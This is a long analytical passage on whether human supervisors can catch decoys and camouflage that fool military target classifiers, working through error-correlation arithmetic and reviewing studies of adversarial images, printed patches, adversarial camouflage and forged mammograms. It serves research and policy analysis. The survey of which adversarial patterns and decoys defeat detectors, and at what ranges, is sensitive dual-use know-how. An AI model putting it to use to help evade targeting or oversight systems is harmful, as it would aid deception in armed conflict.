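Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation, thinks the debate pays too much attention to the person who makes the final decision. His account of human control in *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018) also includes the commander's instructions, operational planning, the rules for using force, weapons testing, training, legal review and the study of past mistakes. A force that finds a weakness in its software can compensate for it at any of these points.

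Lewis's evidence comes from Afghanistan, where the international force was trying to kill fewer civilians. Analysts studied several hundred incidents and identified the main causes in each type of operation. Planners then began to place troops and snipers in better positions beforehand, which reduced the need for artillery and bombs. Commanders also devoted more surveillance to learning what normal life in an area looked like, so that soldiers would be less likely to mistake it for enemy activity. The force caused fewer civilian casualties over time. Lewis thinks a key reason was that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. However, the force made many changes at once, and he does not separate their effects.

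Lewis also considers a machine whose data all points to the same false conclusion, which is what a good decoy is meant to produce. His remedy is to compare data from several systems. A painted outline of a bomber may fool a camera, but a radar would find no aircraft there. A supervisor with both sources could question the label. A second computer program could do the same, so Lewis's remedy is a stronger argument for a second sensor than for a person.

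Supervisors also need to know how far to trust the machine. Lewis says that in Iraq and Afghanistan some troops left capable new equipment unused because they were unfamiliar with it, while some radar operators overestimated the quality of their information. He recommends training with the actual equipment before deployment, and exercises that measure how well it performs. A supervisor who has seen a classifier fail in snow will have a reason to check its classifications more carefully when it snows.

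Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), give more detailed advice on the same problem in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. Automation bias means following a machine's output when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. They trace it to the user, the design of the machine and the organisation that runs it.

- **Users** often misjudge what a system can do. A president of Tesla who was testing its Autopilot reported driving past exits because he was busy with emails and calls. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards to make sure that users understand the system, with requalification where needed. Retraining a target classifier could be a reason to requalify its supervisors, because its weaknesses may have changed.
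- **Design** can overwhelm even experts. Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, the cockpit produced so many warnings that the pilots failed to recognise a stall, although one of the alarms was announcing it. The recommendation is to design controls and displays around human limits, keep them consistent and explain any change. A targeting display that flagged every slightly unusual vehicle might recreate the pilots' problem.
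- **Organisations** teach their members whom to believe. The US Army trained its Patriot crews to rely on automation and the Navy trained its Aegis crews to rely on their own judgement, and both services shot down aircraft by mistake. Kahn and colleagues want armed forces to review such policies whenever the technology changes.

None of these accidents involved an enemy disguising a target, and case studies cannot show how many errors the recommendations would prevent. Kahn and colleagues also exclude time pressure, workload and stress from their study, though they acknowledge that these can worsen automation bias. A supervisor with a few seconds to review a nomination may face all three.

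They nevertheless call automation bias "tractable", whereas Heller cites research suggesting that it may be intractable. He reports that expertise, teamwork and warnings do not remove it. They may disagree partly because each side tries to change something different. Heller is pessimistic about changing how people think. He mentions one promising way to counter the effects of emotion, rearranging the situation in which people choose, but dismisses it because armies cannot choose the situations their soldiers meet in combat. That objection holds for an infantry patrol but much less for a supervisor at a screen, because the army chooses the supervisor's display, the number of nominations per hour and, in many operations, the time allowed for each.

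Lauren Kahn has since become more critical of the slogan "human in the loop", though not of human involvement. She writes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that it creates "a false sense of security". The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots not to touch the control stick during takeoff from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer handles the launch better and manual corrections make a crash more likely. A supervisor's interventions can do harm in the same way if the machine is usually right. But a catapult launch is a familiar event that engineers can test repeatedly, and no adversary is altering the ship to confuse the computer.

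### The reply from those who favour supervision

Defenders of supervision can accept most of the evidence about human weakness. Scharre's argument for a human fail-safe depends on people making different mistakes from the machine, even if they make many. Heller's exhausted recruit might misread a frightened face and still know that a school bus is not an ostrich. Even the Breaking Defense article, which is sceptical of supervisors, notes that image software confuses objects no person would, such as a baseball bat and a toothbrush.

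To judge whether supervision helps, we therefore need to know more than how people err. We also need the error overlap, the degree to which the person and the classifier are wrong on the same cases. A mediocre supervisor can correct many of the classifier's errors if their own mistakes fall on other cases, but even an excellent supervisor cannot correct errors caused by decoys that fool them too. The hospital's arches give both sides reason for caution, because people there were misled by the kind of superficial resemblance that also misleads software.

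Supporters of certification acknowledge that it has a gap. Cummings says that engineers do not know how to predict when a vision system will misidentify something, especially in unforeseen conditions. A weapon may therefore pass every test and then encounter a trick invented afterward. A supervisor will at least be present when the trick is used and have a chance to catch it, but will not have seen it before either.

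If certification requires a weapon to do better than people in similar circumstances, testers cannot know whether it has passed without measuring how people perform against the same decoys and camouflage.

### The facts in dispute

Several disagreements between these positions are factual, and experiments and wartime records could help resolve them. One is whether people see through what fools a classifier. Defenders of supervision expect that people often do, at least when the machine's error is bizarre. Heuer's work suggests that people often will not when a decoy stands where they expect a real target. Researchers could test this by showing the same disguised and undisguised objects to people and classifiers and counting the errors they share.

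A supervisor who could recognise a decoy by examining it carefully may not do so, because the decoy may come after hundreds of ordinary nominations and look no different on the screen. Heller's evidence on attention suggests that supervisors will miss it. Lewis's proposals rely on training and experience with the software's weaknesses to teach supervisors when to slow down.

Supervisors who become suspicious must act on their suspicion, perhaps when the classifier has given its label high confidence and a commander is waiting. Heller expects most of them to defer to the machine. Kahn and colleagues think the result depends heavily on how the organisation has trained them and what its rules encourage. The wrong attack goes ahead if supervisors fail at any one of recognising, noticing or acting, so doing well at one does not make up for failing at another.

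The case for relying on machine safeguards instead of a supervisor depends on how well those safeguards detect the same deceptions. A second sensor may expose a painted aircraft but not a heated, full-sized dummy. A software check for unfamiliar inputs may flag a striped truck but miss a decoy that closely resembles the training images. A supervisor who catches only a minority of decoys would still be worth having if the machine's checks miss those decoys and the supervisor rejects few real targets. If the checks catch the same decoys with less delay and reject fewer real targets, the case for a supervisor would rest mainly on law and moral responsibility.

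## How much protection a second, fallible judge can give

A supervisor can prevent many attacks on decoys without recognizing every decoy. If a weapon attacks only after the classifier has nominated an object and a supervisor has approved it, a decoy must fool both to be attacked. How often that happens depends on how easily decoys fool each of them and on whether the two tend to be fooled by the same decoys.

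### The chance of fooling both

Suppose a classifier takes 10% of an enemy's decoys for real targets, and a supervisor who looked at all the decoys would take 20% of them for real. These rates are hypothetical, like the others in the worked examples below. If the errors were independent, the supervisor would be wrong about 20% of the decoys that fooled the classifier, so 2% of all decoys would fool both. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the general formula:

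P(both) = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

If the classifier's error rate is p, the supervisor's is q, and the correlation between their errors is r, the probability that both misjudge a decoy is pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). The correlation is zero when the errors are independent and rises as they coincide more often. With p = 0.10, q = 0.20 and r = 0.5, the probability is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.08, or 8%. That is four times the 2% of decoys that would get through if the errors were independent, although each judge's error rate is the same in both cases.

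A supervisor who reviews nominations sees only the decoys that have already fooled the classifier, 100 out of every 1,000. If their errors were independent, the supervisor would reject 80 of those 100. With r = 0.5 the supervisor would reject only 20, and with r = 0.67 none. Yet in all three cases the supervisor would score 80% on a random sample of decoys. An armed force that wants to know how much protection its supervisors add therefore has to test them on decoys that its own classifier gets wrong.

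*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed measuring the overlap by counting how often two judges are both right or both wrong about the same image, then allowing for the agreement expected by chance. Judges who are 90% and 80% accurate would agree on 74% of images by chance, because both would be right on 72% and both wrong on 2%. In the example with r = 0.5 they agree on 86%, which is 12 percentage points above chance out of a possible 26. This gives an "error consistency" of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Geirhos and colleagues found values little above zero between people and the image classifiers of the time, though the pictures they used were not designed as decoys.

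Errors can overlap even if the supervisor and the classifier work in isolation, because some cases are harder for both. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) makes this point about specialists who check X-ray films for breast cancer with software that marks suspicious features. The same reasoning applies to decoys. Suppose 800 of 1,000 decoys are crude and fool the classifier 2.5% of the time and the supervisor 5% of the time. The other 200 are elaborate and fool the classifier 40% of the time and the supervisor 80%. Overall, the classifier is fooled 10% of the time and the supervisor 20%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, 65 decoys would fool both, 64 of them elaborate, compared with 20 if the errors were independent across all 1,000.

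The order in which a supervisor sees the image and the classifier's label also matters. Strigini and colleagues thought specialists would be less open to bias if they examined the film alone before looking at the software's marks, although examining both together seemed faster. A supervisor who starts from the classifier's box and label works the faster way and may mistake the label for new evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this "correlation neglect". Suppose a supervisor thinks an object is equally likely to be a launcher or a dummy, then notices an outline that is four times as common among real launchers. The chance that it is real rises to 80%. If the classifier reacted to the same outline, its label adds no evidence. A supervisor who counts the label as separate evidence of equal strength will arrive at 94%.

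Nobody has a well-founded general value for this kind of dependence, even in fields that have needed one for decades. Nuclear engineers use a method called THERP to estimate how likely an operator is to fail at one action after failing at another. If the operator would normally fail at the second action 20% of the time, THERP raises the figure to 24% for "low" dependence and 60% for "high" dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that these levels never had a documented basis. Their estimates, from students running a simulated reactor, ranged from 20% to 100% dependence across eight pairs of actions, but each relied on only one or two double failures. Double failures will be even harder to count in war, because a force may never learn that it attacked a decoy.

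The overlap between human and AI errors may be hard to remove. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that prompts meant to make AI forecasters err on different questions from people had only limited success.

### Two hundred nominations

An estimate of the protection a supervisor gives must also count false vetoes, in which the supervisor rejects a real target. Suppose a classifier nominates 200 objects, of which 150 are real targets and 50 are decoys. Without a supervisor, the force attacks all of them. A supervisor who rejects 80% of the decoys and 5% of the real targets cuts the attacks on decoys from 50 to 10 and lets 7 or 8 real targets go. The force avoids about five attacks on decoys for each real target it lets go.

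If the decoys also fool people, the supervisor might reject only 30% of them. The supervisor could still have the same 20% error rate over all decoys, because a correlation of about 0.42 between the supervisor's errors and the classifier's is enough to produce the drop. The force then attacks 35 decoys and still loses 7 or 8 real targets, so it avoids only two wasted attacks for each real target lost. That may be worthwhile if missiles are scarce, but much less so if the real targets are launchers about to fire.

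Now suppose a warning about decoys makes the supervisor suspicious, and false vetoes rise from 5% to 20%. The force loses 30 real targets. To work out how many more decoys the supervisor would catch, it helps to separate sensitivity from response bias, as *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) does. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, and response bias is how readily the person reports an error. A warning may make the supervisor readier to report errors without making them any better at recognizing them.

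*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper about testing how well people use AI, gives the standard formula for sensitivity:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

H is the share of errors that the person catches, FA is the share of correct items that the person wrongly rejects, and Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. When H is 80% and FA is 5%, the positions are 0.84 and −1.64, so the sensitivity d′, which is the difference between them, is about 2.5. If d′ stays the same while FA rises to 20%, the supervisor will catch 95% of the decoys. The force then attacks 7 or 8 fewer decoys than before the warning, but the supervisor wrongly rejects 22 or 23 more real targets. For decoys that also fool people, the same change raises the catch rate from 30% to about 61%.

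| Supervisor and decoys | Attacks on decoys | Real targets lost | Correct decisions out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Normal caution, ordinary decoys | 10 | 7.5 | 182.5 |
| Normal caution, convincing decoys | 35 | 7.5 | 157.5 |
| Suspicious, ordinary decoys | 2.5 | 30 | 167.5 |
| Suspicious, convincing decoys | 19.5 | 30 | 150.5 |

The halves appear because these are averages. When decoys are convincing, a suspicious supervisor leads to about as many correct decisions as no supervisor, but the mistakes are different.

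Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is. When real targets outnumber decoys by three to one and both mistakes are equally bad, a supervisor should reject an object only if its appearance is at least three times as likely for a decoy as for a real target. The supervisor with normal caution roughly follows this rule against ordinary decoys. The suspicious one would be right to reject so freely if a wrong attack were about eight times as bad as a lost target, which could easily be true if the false targets were school buses rather than plywood launchers.

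A yes-or-no veto also discards information about how sure the supervisor is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had 145 people and five image classifiers label distorted photographs of everyday objects, then combined their answers statistically. On the most distorted photographs, the combined answers were right 64% of the time. Adding people's ratings of their own confidence (low, medium or high) raised this to 69%. A supervisor's answer of "probably a dummy" could prompt a second look from another angle.

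Steyvers and colleagues identify the correlation between human and machine judgements as the main limit on the gains from combining them, and found that the two also need to be fairly close in accuracy. Guo and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together beat the better of the two in only 30% of cases. Beating the better of the two is a demanding standard for a supervisor whose main purpose is to prevent one serious kind of error, but the result is a reason not to assume that two judges are better than one.

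### Examining, seeing through and acting

To reject a decoy, a supervisor must examine it, recognize it as a decoy and act on that judgment. The catch rate is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each measured on the decoys for which the previous steps succeeded. If each probability is 90%, the supervisor catches 73% of the decoys.

If the pace allows the supervisor to examine only 30% of nominations properly, the catch rate falls to 24%, or 12 of the 50 decoys in the example. Training that made the supervisor perfect at recognising decoys would raise the rate only to 27%, whereas enough time to examine 60% of nominations would raise it to 49%. A supervisor who examines everything and recognises 90% of decoys, but overrules a confident machine only one time in five, catches 18%. Experiments are needed to establish how often people defer to the machine in this way.

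Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the process more finely. They ask whether the right information is available, whether the person notices it and interprets it correctly, whether the person is able to intervene, and whether an intervention is feasible. If a dummy launcher looks exactly like a real one on the only camera, the supervisor lacks the information, and extra time or confidence will not help. A broken video link removes the chance to intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so.

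The steps also affect one another. Supervisors who expect a commander to overrule them may stop examining nominations carefully. This can be hard to detect from a record of false vetoes, because a supervisor who approves everything never vetoes anything.

### Targets the classifier never nominated

If the supervisor reviews only the classifier's nominations, a decoy draws an attack only when both are wrong, but a real target escapes when either is wrong. Suppose the 150 real targets in the example are part of a force of 200 vehicles, and camouflage hid the other 50 from the classifier. The supervisor never sees those 50, and false vetoes let another 7 or 8 escape, which raises the share that escapes from 25% to about 29%. Even a highly skilled supervisor cannot reduce the number of missed targets this way, and every false veto adds to it.

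Even a supervisor who searches the whole image may find few of the vehicles that the software missed. The cancer specialists in the study by Strigini and colleagues had the complete X-ray film and were told not to ignore the areas that the software had left unmarked. In the study's numerical example, which uses invented but realistic values, the specialists miss 40% of the difficult cancers that the software has marked and 90% of those it has not. If supervisors likewise found a tenth of the 50 camouflaged vehicles that the software missed, they would recover 5, fewer than they lost through false vetoes.

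Designers could instead lower the classifier's threshold, so that a person can judge some of the targets it would otherwise miss. But if the change adds 20 hidden vehicles and 200 rocks to the 200 objects the supervisor already reviews, the total rises to 420. Unless the force provides more time or staff, the supervisor will examine each object less carefully and may approve more decoys.

### An enemy who adapts

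Fooling two judges does not always take an enemy more effort than fooling one. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) describes the same problem in computer networks. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each server needs more effort for every server added, but one who finds a flaw that all the servers share can break into the rest with almost no extra effort.

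A painted outline of an aircraft may fool a classifier but not a human supervisor, who sees that it is flat. The enemy then has to build something more expensive, such as a full-sized dummy. But a dummy good enough to fool the supervisor will often fool the classifier too, so supervision adds no cost for an enemy who already builds such dummies. The enemy can also exploit a suspicious supervisor by making real launchers look like dummies, for example by leaving them in the open with a few badly fitting panels.

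The enemy chooses how elaborate its decoys are as well as how many to build, so past error rates are a poor guide to future ones. In the earlier example with crude and elaborate decoys, 6.5% of all decoys fooled both judges. If the enemy stops building the crude ones, the figure rises to 32%, although neither judge has become worse at recognising either kind. Littlewood and Strigini note that the mix of attacks is "under the control of attackers" and recommend measuring defences separately for each type of attack. A force that had done so could have predicted the 32%, but it would have no figures for a type of decoy it had never seen.

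The enemy can also choose between decoys and camouflage. When supervisors review only the targets the software nominates, camouflage such as the stripes on Russian trucks has the advantage of needing to fool only the software.

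## Whether people and classifiers are fooled by the same images

How often people and classifiers make the same mistakes depends on what the enemy has changed. Some adversarial patterns disturb only the details that the classifier relies on, so a person can still see the truck. A good decoy changes what the picture shows, so it can fool both the person and the classifier. Researchers have tested both kinds of deception, mostly with digital images and seldom with military vehicles.

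### A glance and a long look

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested on 38 people whether adversarial changes to photographs affect people, which most researchers had until then assumed they did not. They altered photographs so that image classifiers would mistake a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake or broccoli for cabbage, or the reverse. Each picture appeared for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by random black-and-white patterns to cut short further processing. Participants pressed one of two buttons to name the object.

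People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals or on control pictures, to which the researchers had added the same patterns upside down. An upside-down pattern adds as much clutter but hardly affects a classifier. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points over the control, apparently using the same data.

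In another part of the experiment, both answer choices were wrong. For example, people might see a picture of an airplane, altered so that classifiers would call it a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the classifiers' wrong answer more often than chance. The alterations therefore pushed people towards the same mistake as the classifiers, rather than only making the pictures harder to see.

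The altered pictures generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they wanted. A supervisor normally has several seconds, far longer than the glimpse in this experiment. But the officer who agreed with one nomination after another from Maven's algorithm in quick succession may have done little more than glance at some of them, and people are most likely to make the same errors as the classifier when they look that briefly.

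More time does not remove the effect completely. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test without a time limit, people mislabelled 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The alterations in this test were strong enough to see, and the researchers accept that some may simply have covered up useful details, such as the shape of an ear.

They therefore ran three more experiments with fainter alterations, each on nearly 400 people. Participants looked at two almost identical versions of a photograph for as long as they liked and picked the one that looked more like a cat, for example, even if the photograph showed something else. They picked the version that classifiers scored as more cat-like about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

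This is good evidence that people and classifiers respond to some of the same faint signals, but weak evidence that a supervisor would be misled, because neither answer contradicted what the photograph plainly showed. Someone with time to look at a truck with such a pattern on it will almost certainly still recognize it.

### Guessing what the machine saw

Researchers can also produce abstract patterns that mean nothing to most people but that a classifier confidently labels as a bagel or a baseball. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) showed 48 of these patterns to 200 people, told them that a machine had labelled each one, and asked them to choose between the machine's label and a random one. People chose the machine's label 74% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

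If people really saw a bagel in the pattern, a supervisor might see a launcher in a pattern for the same reason. But people agreed with the machine less often as the choice became harder. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the results and found that people chose the machine's label only 62% of the time when the alternative was the machine's second choice. When they could choose from all 48 labels, they agreed with the machine on about 10% of the patterns, compared with the 2% expected from guessing.

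Zhou and Firestone had described this last result differently, reporting that 88% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. But a participant could meet that standard by matching the machine on just two of the 48 patterns, and none of the 335 people who took the two versions of this test matched it on 24 or more.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran an experiment to find out how people were choosing. They took ten of the patterns and offered four labels for each, all naming objects that shared some obvious feature with the pattern. For a pattern with a bright orange curve, the choices were "lighter", "missile", "table lamp" and the classifier's label, "volcano". People chose the classifier's label 28.5% of the time, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing. Another group, whose alternatives were random labels, chose it 49.8% of the time. People seem to have been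 using features such as colours and curves to rule out unlikely labels, without recognising objects such as the volcano.

None of these tests let people answer that the picture showed nothing. A supervisor can give that answer, so the results probably overstate how often a person would accept a meaningless pattern as a real object. However, a supervisor who reviews a nomination only has to decide whether the classifier's label fits, not name the object. The label "missile" seems to fit a bright orange curve fairly well when nobody offers an alternative such as "table lamp".

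### Blurred and noisy pictures

Fog, smoke and cheap cameras can degrade an image even when no enemy is attempting deception. People used to cope with such distortions much better than classifiers did. In their review of earlier work, Veerabadran and colleagues mention one explanation, which is that classifiers rely heavily on texture while people rely more on shape. If this is right, zebra stripes on a truck should mislead a classifier more than a person, because they change the truck's surface but not its outline.

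The human advantage has shrunk. According to the same review, classifiers became more robust as developers made them larger and trained them on more images, and by 2023 they had overtaken people on some kinds of image noise. Developers have kept enlarging their models, so the gap is probably even narrower now. But people and classifiers continued to make systematically different errors, so a supervisor who is worse than the software at reading foggy pictures may still correct some of its mistakes.

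A supervisor also needs to know how to read the kind of image the classifier uses. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes, works at night and through vegetation, but its images are grainy and full of artefacts. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues show radar images of several military vehicles and say that a layperson probably could not tell them apart, though a trained analyst could. Software has correctly labelled more than 99% of the vehicles in one public collection of radar images, although each vehicle in that collection is already centred and cropped. Experiments with photographs of cats and dogs give little idea of how well a supervisor would check a classifier that works from radar.

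### Radiologists and forged mammograms

Few experiments have asked experts to catch deliberate tampering with images from their own field. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, did so with mammograms, X-ray images used to look for breast cancer. They trained a diagnostic model on images from a hospital in Pittsburgh, then used a second program to forge versions of images, either inserting what looked like cancerous tissue into a healthy breast or removing it from a diseased one.

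The forgeries fooled the diagnostic model on 251 (69%) of the 363 images whose originals it had diagnosed correctly. Removing a cancer fooled it in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting one fooled it in 209 of 319.

Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged whether images were real or fake. They worked alone and could take as long as they thought reasonable. In the main test, each saw 436 images, half of them forged, and took 51 to 136 minutes, or 7 to 19 seconds per image. Afterwards they studied 100 forgeries beside the originals and took a second test on 440 new images.

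| Radiologist's experience | Forgeries caught, before training | Real images not accepted as real, before | Forgeries caught, after training | Real images not accepted as real, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 6% | 30% | 15% |
| 13 years | 51% | 35% | 65% | 51% |
| 12 years | 35% | 0% | 51% | 3% |
| 7 years | 71% | 6% | 70% | 5% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 39% | 27% | 35% |

The radiologists' performance varied widely, and neither long experience nor slow work explains who did well. The best radiologist had seven years' experience and was also the fastest in the main test. A supervisor with this radiologist's rejection rates would reject about 35 of 50 decoys and 9 of 150 real targets. A supervisor with the least experienced radiologist's rates would reject 22 of the decoys and almost 60 of the real targets, and would do more harm than good unless attacks on decoys had very serious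 consequences.

The training results are also weaker than they first appear. After the training, the radiologist with 13 years' experience caught 14 percentage points more forgeries but also doubted 16 points more real images. This radiologist's sensitivity (d′) was about 0.4 both before and after, so the training had made them more suspicious but no better at telling forgeries from real images. The radiologist with 12 years' experience did improve, while the least experienced one got worse at catching forgeries. Five people are too few to show which of these outcomes is typical, and the training consisted only of looking at examples, without explanation.

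Suspicion led the radiologists to doubt real images. Before the main test, the five radiologists judged 100 images without being told that all of them were real. The share they failed to accept as real ranged from 8% to 47%, and was at least 40% for three of them, even though they read this type of image for a living. The researchers had shrunk the images, which may have made real ones look odd, but a supervisor of a target classifier will often work from poor video too.

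The experiment does not measure how often the forgeries would have led to a wrong diagnosis, because the radiologists only had to say whether the images were real. But if someone has convincingly erased a tumour, the image no longer shows it, so a radiologist who trusts the image will probably miss the cancer. A full-sized dummy launcher presents a supervisor with the same difficulty. Zhou and colleagues also chose the forgeries at random, not from those that had fooled the diagnostic model. The catch rates therefore don't show how much the radiologists' errors overlap with the model's, and the radiologists might have done better or worse on the forgeries that fooled it.

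Radiologists in a hospital would have had more information than they had in the study. Zhou and colleagues point out that a patient's history and earlier scans can alert a doctor to an image that someone has replaced entirely. Similarly, last week's picture of the same field might help a supervisor by showing that the launcher arrived overnight or has never left any tracks.

### Patterns that people notice and patterns they miss

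Many adversarial patterns are patches, which cover only part of an image and range from gaudy to almost invisible. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, compared two of the less obvious kinds on 28 people. Each person saw 20 pairs of digital images, with a clean image next to an altered copy, and said which was altered or whether both looked the same. People identified the altered image 94.5% of the time with one kind of patch and 4.2% with the other.

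The patch that people usually spotted was noise of limited strength rather than a bold sticker. The participants also had unusual advantages. All of them had a background in machine learning, most knew about adversarial images, and they could compare each altered image with the original. A supervisor will never have a clean copy of the same scene. Nearly every supervisor would therefore probably miss the second kind of patch, which was at least as effective against software. It covered about a seventh of the picture and made four classifiers label everyday objects as toasters at least 99% of the time. When Dutta and Zhang photographed printed versions from several angles, the patch still worked about 70% of the time.

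But someone can miss the patch and still identify the object. A dog with a hidden patch on it still looks like a dog, so a person who reads the label "toaster" will know that the label is wrong, but not why. Similarly, if an enemy used a hidden pattern to make a classifier nominate an ambulance as a tank, a supervisor who can see the ambulance clearly should recognize the mistake. If the pattern makes the classifier ignore a tank, only a supervisor who searches the video has a good chance of finding the tank.

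Because conspicuous patterns attract attention, an enemy may prefer one that looks like ordinary camouflage. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes patterns of angular patches in woodland, desert, urban and other colour schemes. The researchers put them on the clothes of computer-generated people and measured a detector's average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that falls when the detector misses people or reports people who are not there. The score was 0.59 to 0.70 when the people wore random patterns in the same colours, and 0.26 to 0.29 when they wore the adversarial patterns.

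The patterns also weakened other detectors from the same family, including some that the researchers had not used to design the patterns. The average loss was 0.37, though one detector lost only 0.18. The effect depended heavily on colour, and the same shapes in another colour scheme did no better than random patterns. Fading or mud might therefore make the patterns less effective outdoors, but nobody has printed them to test this.

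*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* concludes that a human observer cannot distinguish these patterns from random ones of the same type. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it on people, and they write elsewhere that questions about human observers need separate studies. If the conclusion is right, a supervisor will not be able to tell from the pattern that anything is wrong. The pattern also should not hide a soldier from people any better than normal camouflage does.

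Normal camouflage is a harder problem for the supervisor because it is designed to deceive people. The Fraunhofer paper cites a 2025 study by Van der Burg and colleagues in which standard detectors predicted how well people would find camouflaged targets. The predictions were good enough for the detectors to replace human observers in judging camouflage, although detectors and people differed at close range. This suggests that they make many of the same errors, so a person may well also miss a soldier whom the software misses behind branches.

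### Printed patterns on real vehicles

Nearly all the results so far come from digital images, in which the pattern reaches the classifier exactly as its designer intended. A physical pattern has to work despite the effects of printing, sunlight, camera angle and distance. Woo and Lee (2026, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*) printed patterns on large sheets of paper, placed them on or around three cars, and filmed the cars from about 40 metres above a side street and about 60 metres above a car park.

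On the side street, sheets on the car's roof reduced the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Sheets on the ground around the car were less effective, reducing it to 43% in one test and 75% in another, although they had worked better than roof sheets on digital images. Woo and Lee think this is because a roof sheet moves with the car and stays in view, whereas ground sheets depend on exact placement. In the car park, roof sheets reduced confidence to between 21% and 75% of its normal level.

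Lower confidence does not always mean a missed target. At these rates, a car that normally scores 0.9 would score between 0.18 and 0.68, and whether the detector still reports it depends on the threshold. The field tests compared covered cars with bare ones, so they don't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of hiding part of the roof with paper. In the digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 20%, and an adversarial pattern cut it to 6%, so much of the drop came from covering the roof at all. Woo and Lee also tested only one, fairly old detector and designed the patterns with complete knowledge of how it worked, which an enemy would rarely have.

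*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reports the same problem in simulated aerial images. Adversarial decals made detectors lose a vehicle between 3% and 7% of the time, compared with 1% to 5% for control decals of the same size. The researchers then put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to flying at about 20 to 50 metres. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 comparisons.

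With so few trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 13%. The simulations had predicted 12% for one kind of software, so the test cannot establish whether printing weakened the decals. Shrestha and colleagues also warn against applying the result to full-sized vehicles outdoors. Their simulations show the effect of height more clearly. Against software that labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, the decals succeeded 69% of the time from 19 to 30 metres and less than 4% from above 50.

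RAND's researchers fixed printed patches to a real Jeep, drove it through desert and dense foliage, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). Digital versions of the patches had reduced detection to nearly zero. The printed patches could make the software detect two objects instead of one, but they stopped working when the drone rose above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. Zhang and colleagues estimate that patches would need to be at least as large as a football field to work against an aircraft at a realistic surveillance distance.

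Woo and Lee's results from 40 and 60 metres show that 30 metres is not a general limit. The two teams used different cameras, patches and detectors, and lowering the software's confidence score is easier than making it miss a vehicle. But both RAND's test and the simulations by Shrestha and colleagues suggest that a pattern fails once it becomes small enough in the picture. High-flying reconnaissance aircraft may therefore be hard to fool. A pattern has a better chance against a drone diving on its target in the last seconds, when the operator can see the target most clearly but has little time left to react.

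RAND's researchers found that keeping a classifier's design secret would help only a little. In a digital test on a simple classifier that was normally right 73% of the time, an attacker who knew everything about it could reduce its accuracy to 8%, and one who had to guess at both its design and its training data could still reduce it to 18%. The researchers thought the greater obstacle for attackers was getting the pattern to work outdoors.

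They add that video gives the software many chances to identify a vehicle. Even if a pattern worked on 99% of frames, they calculate, the software would correctly identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for a tracking program to follow it. This calculation assumes that the result on each frame is independent of the others. But consecutive frames show almost the same view, so a pattern that works on one will usually work on the next. The software could therefore miss the vehicle for much longer than 3.3 seconds and then identify it in several frames in a row.

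Some tricks that fool software also make people look more closely. Zhang and colleagues added simulated corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that appear as bright spots on radar, to radar images of vehicles. The detector's average precision fell from 57% to 32%, and retraining brought it back to 56%. The researchers note that an unexplained bright spot might in any case prompt the other side to send a camera or ask an analyst to check.

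The RAND study concludes that adversarial patterns for hiding objects are less of a threat to the US military than academic research implies, and that an enemy can often get a better result more cheaply by other means. It did not examine decoys. Its newest references date from 2022, and the camouflage-like patterns of 2026 may prove more practical. But if the conclusion still holds, the deceptions that people see through most easily will be uncommon in war. Supervisors will more often face nets, branches and dummy vehicles, which armies used to fool human observers long before classifiers existed.

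## How often decoys and camouflage have deceived people in war

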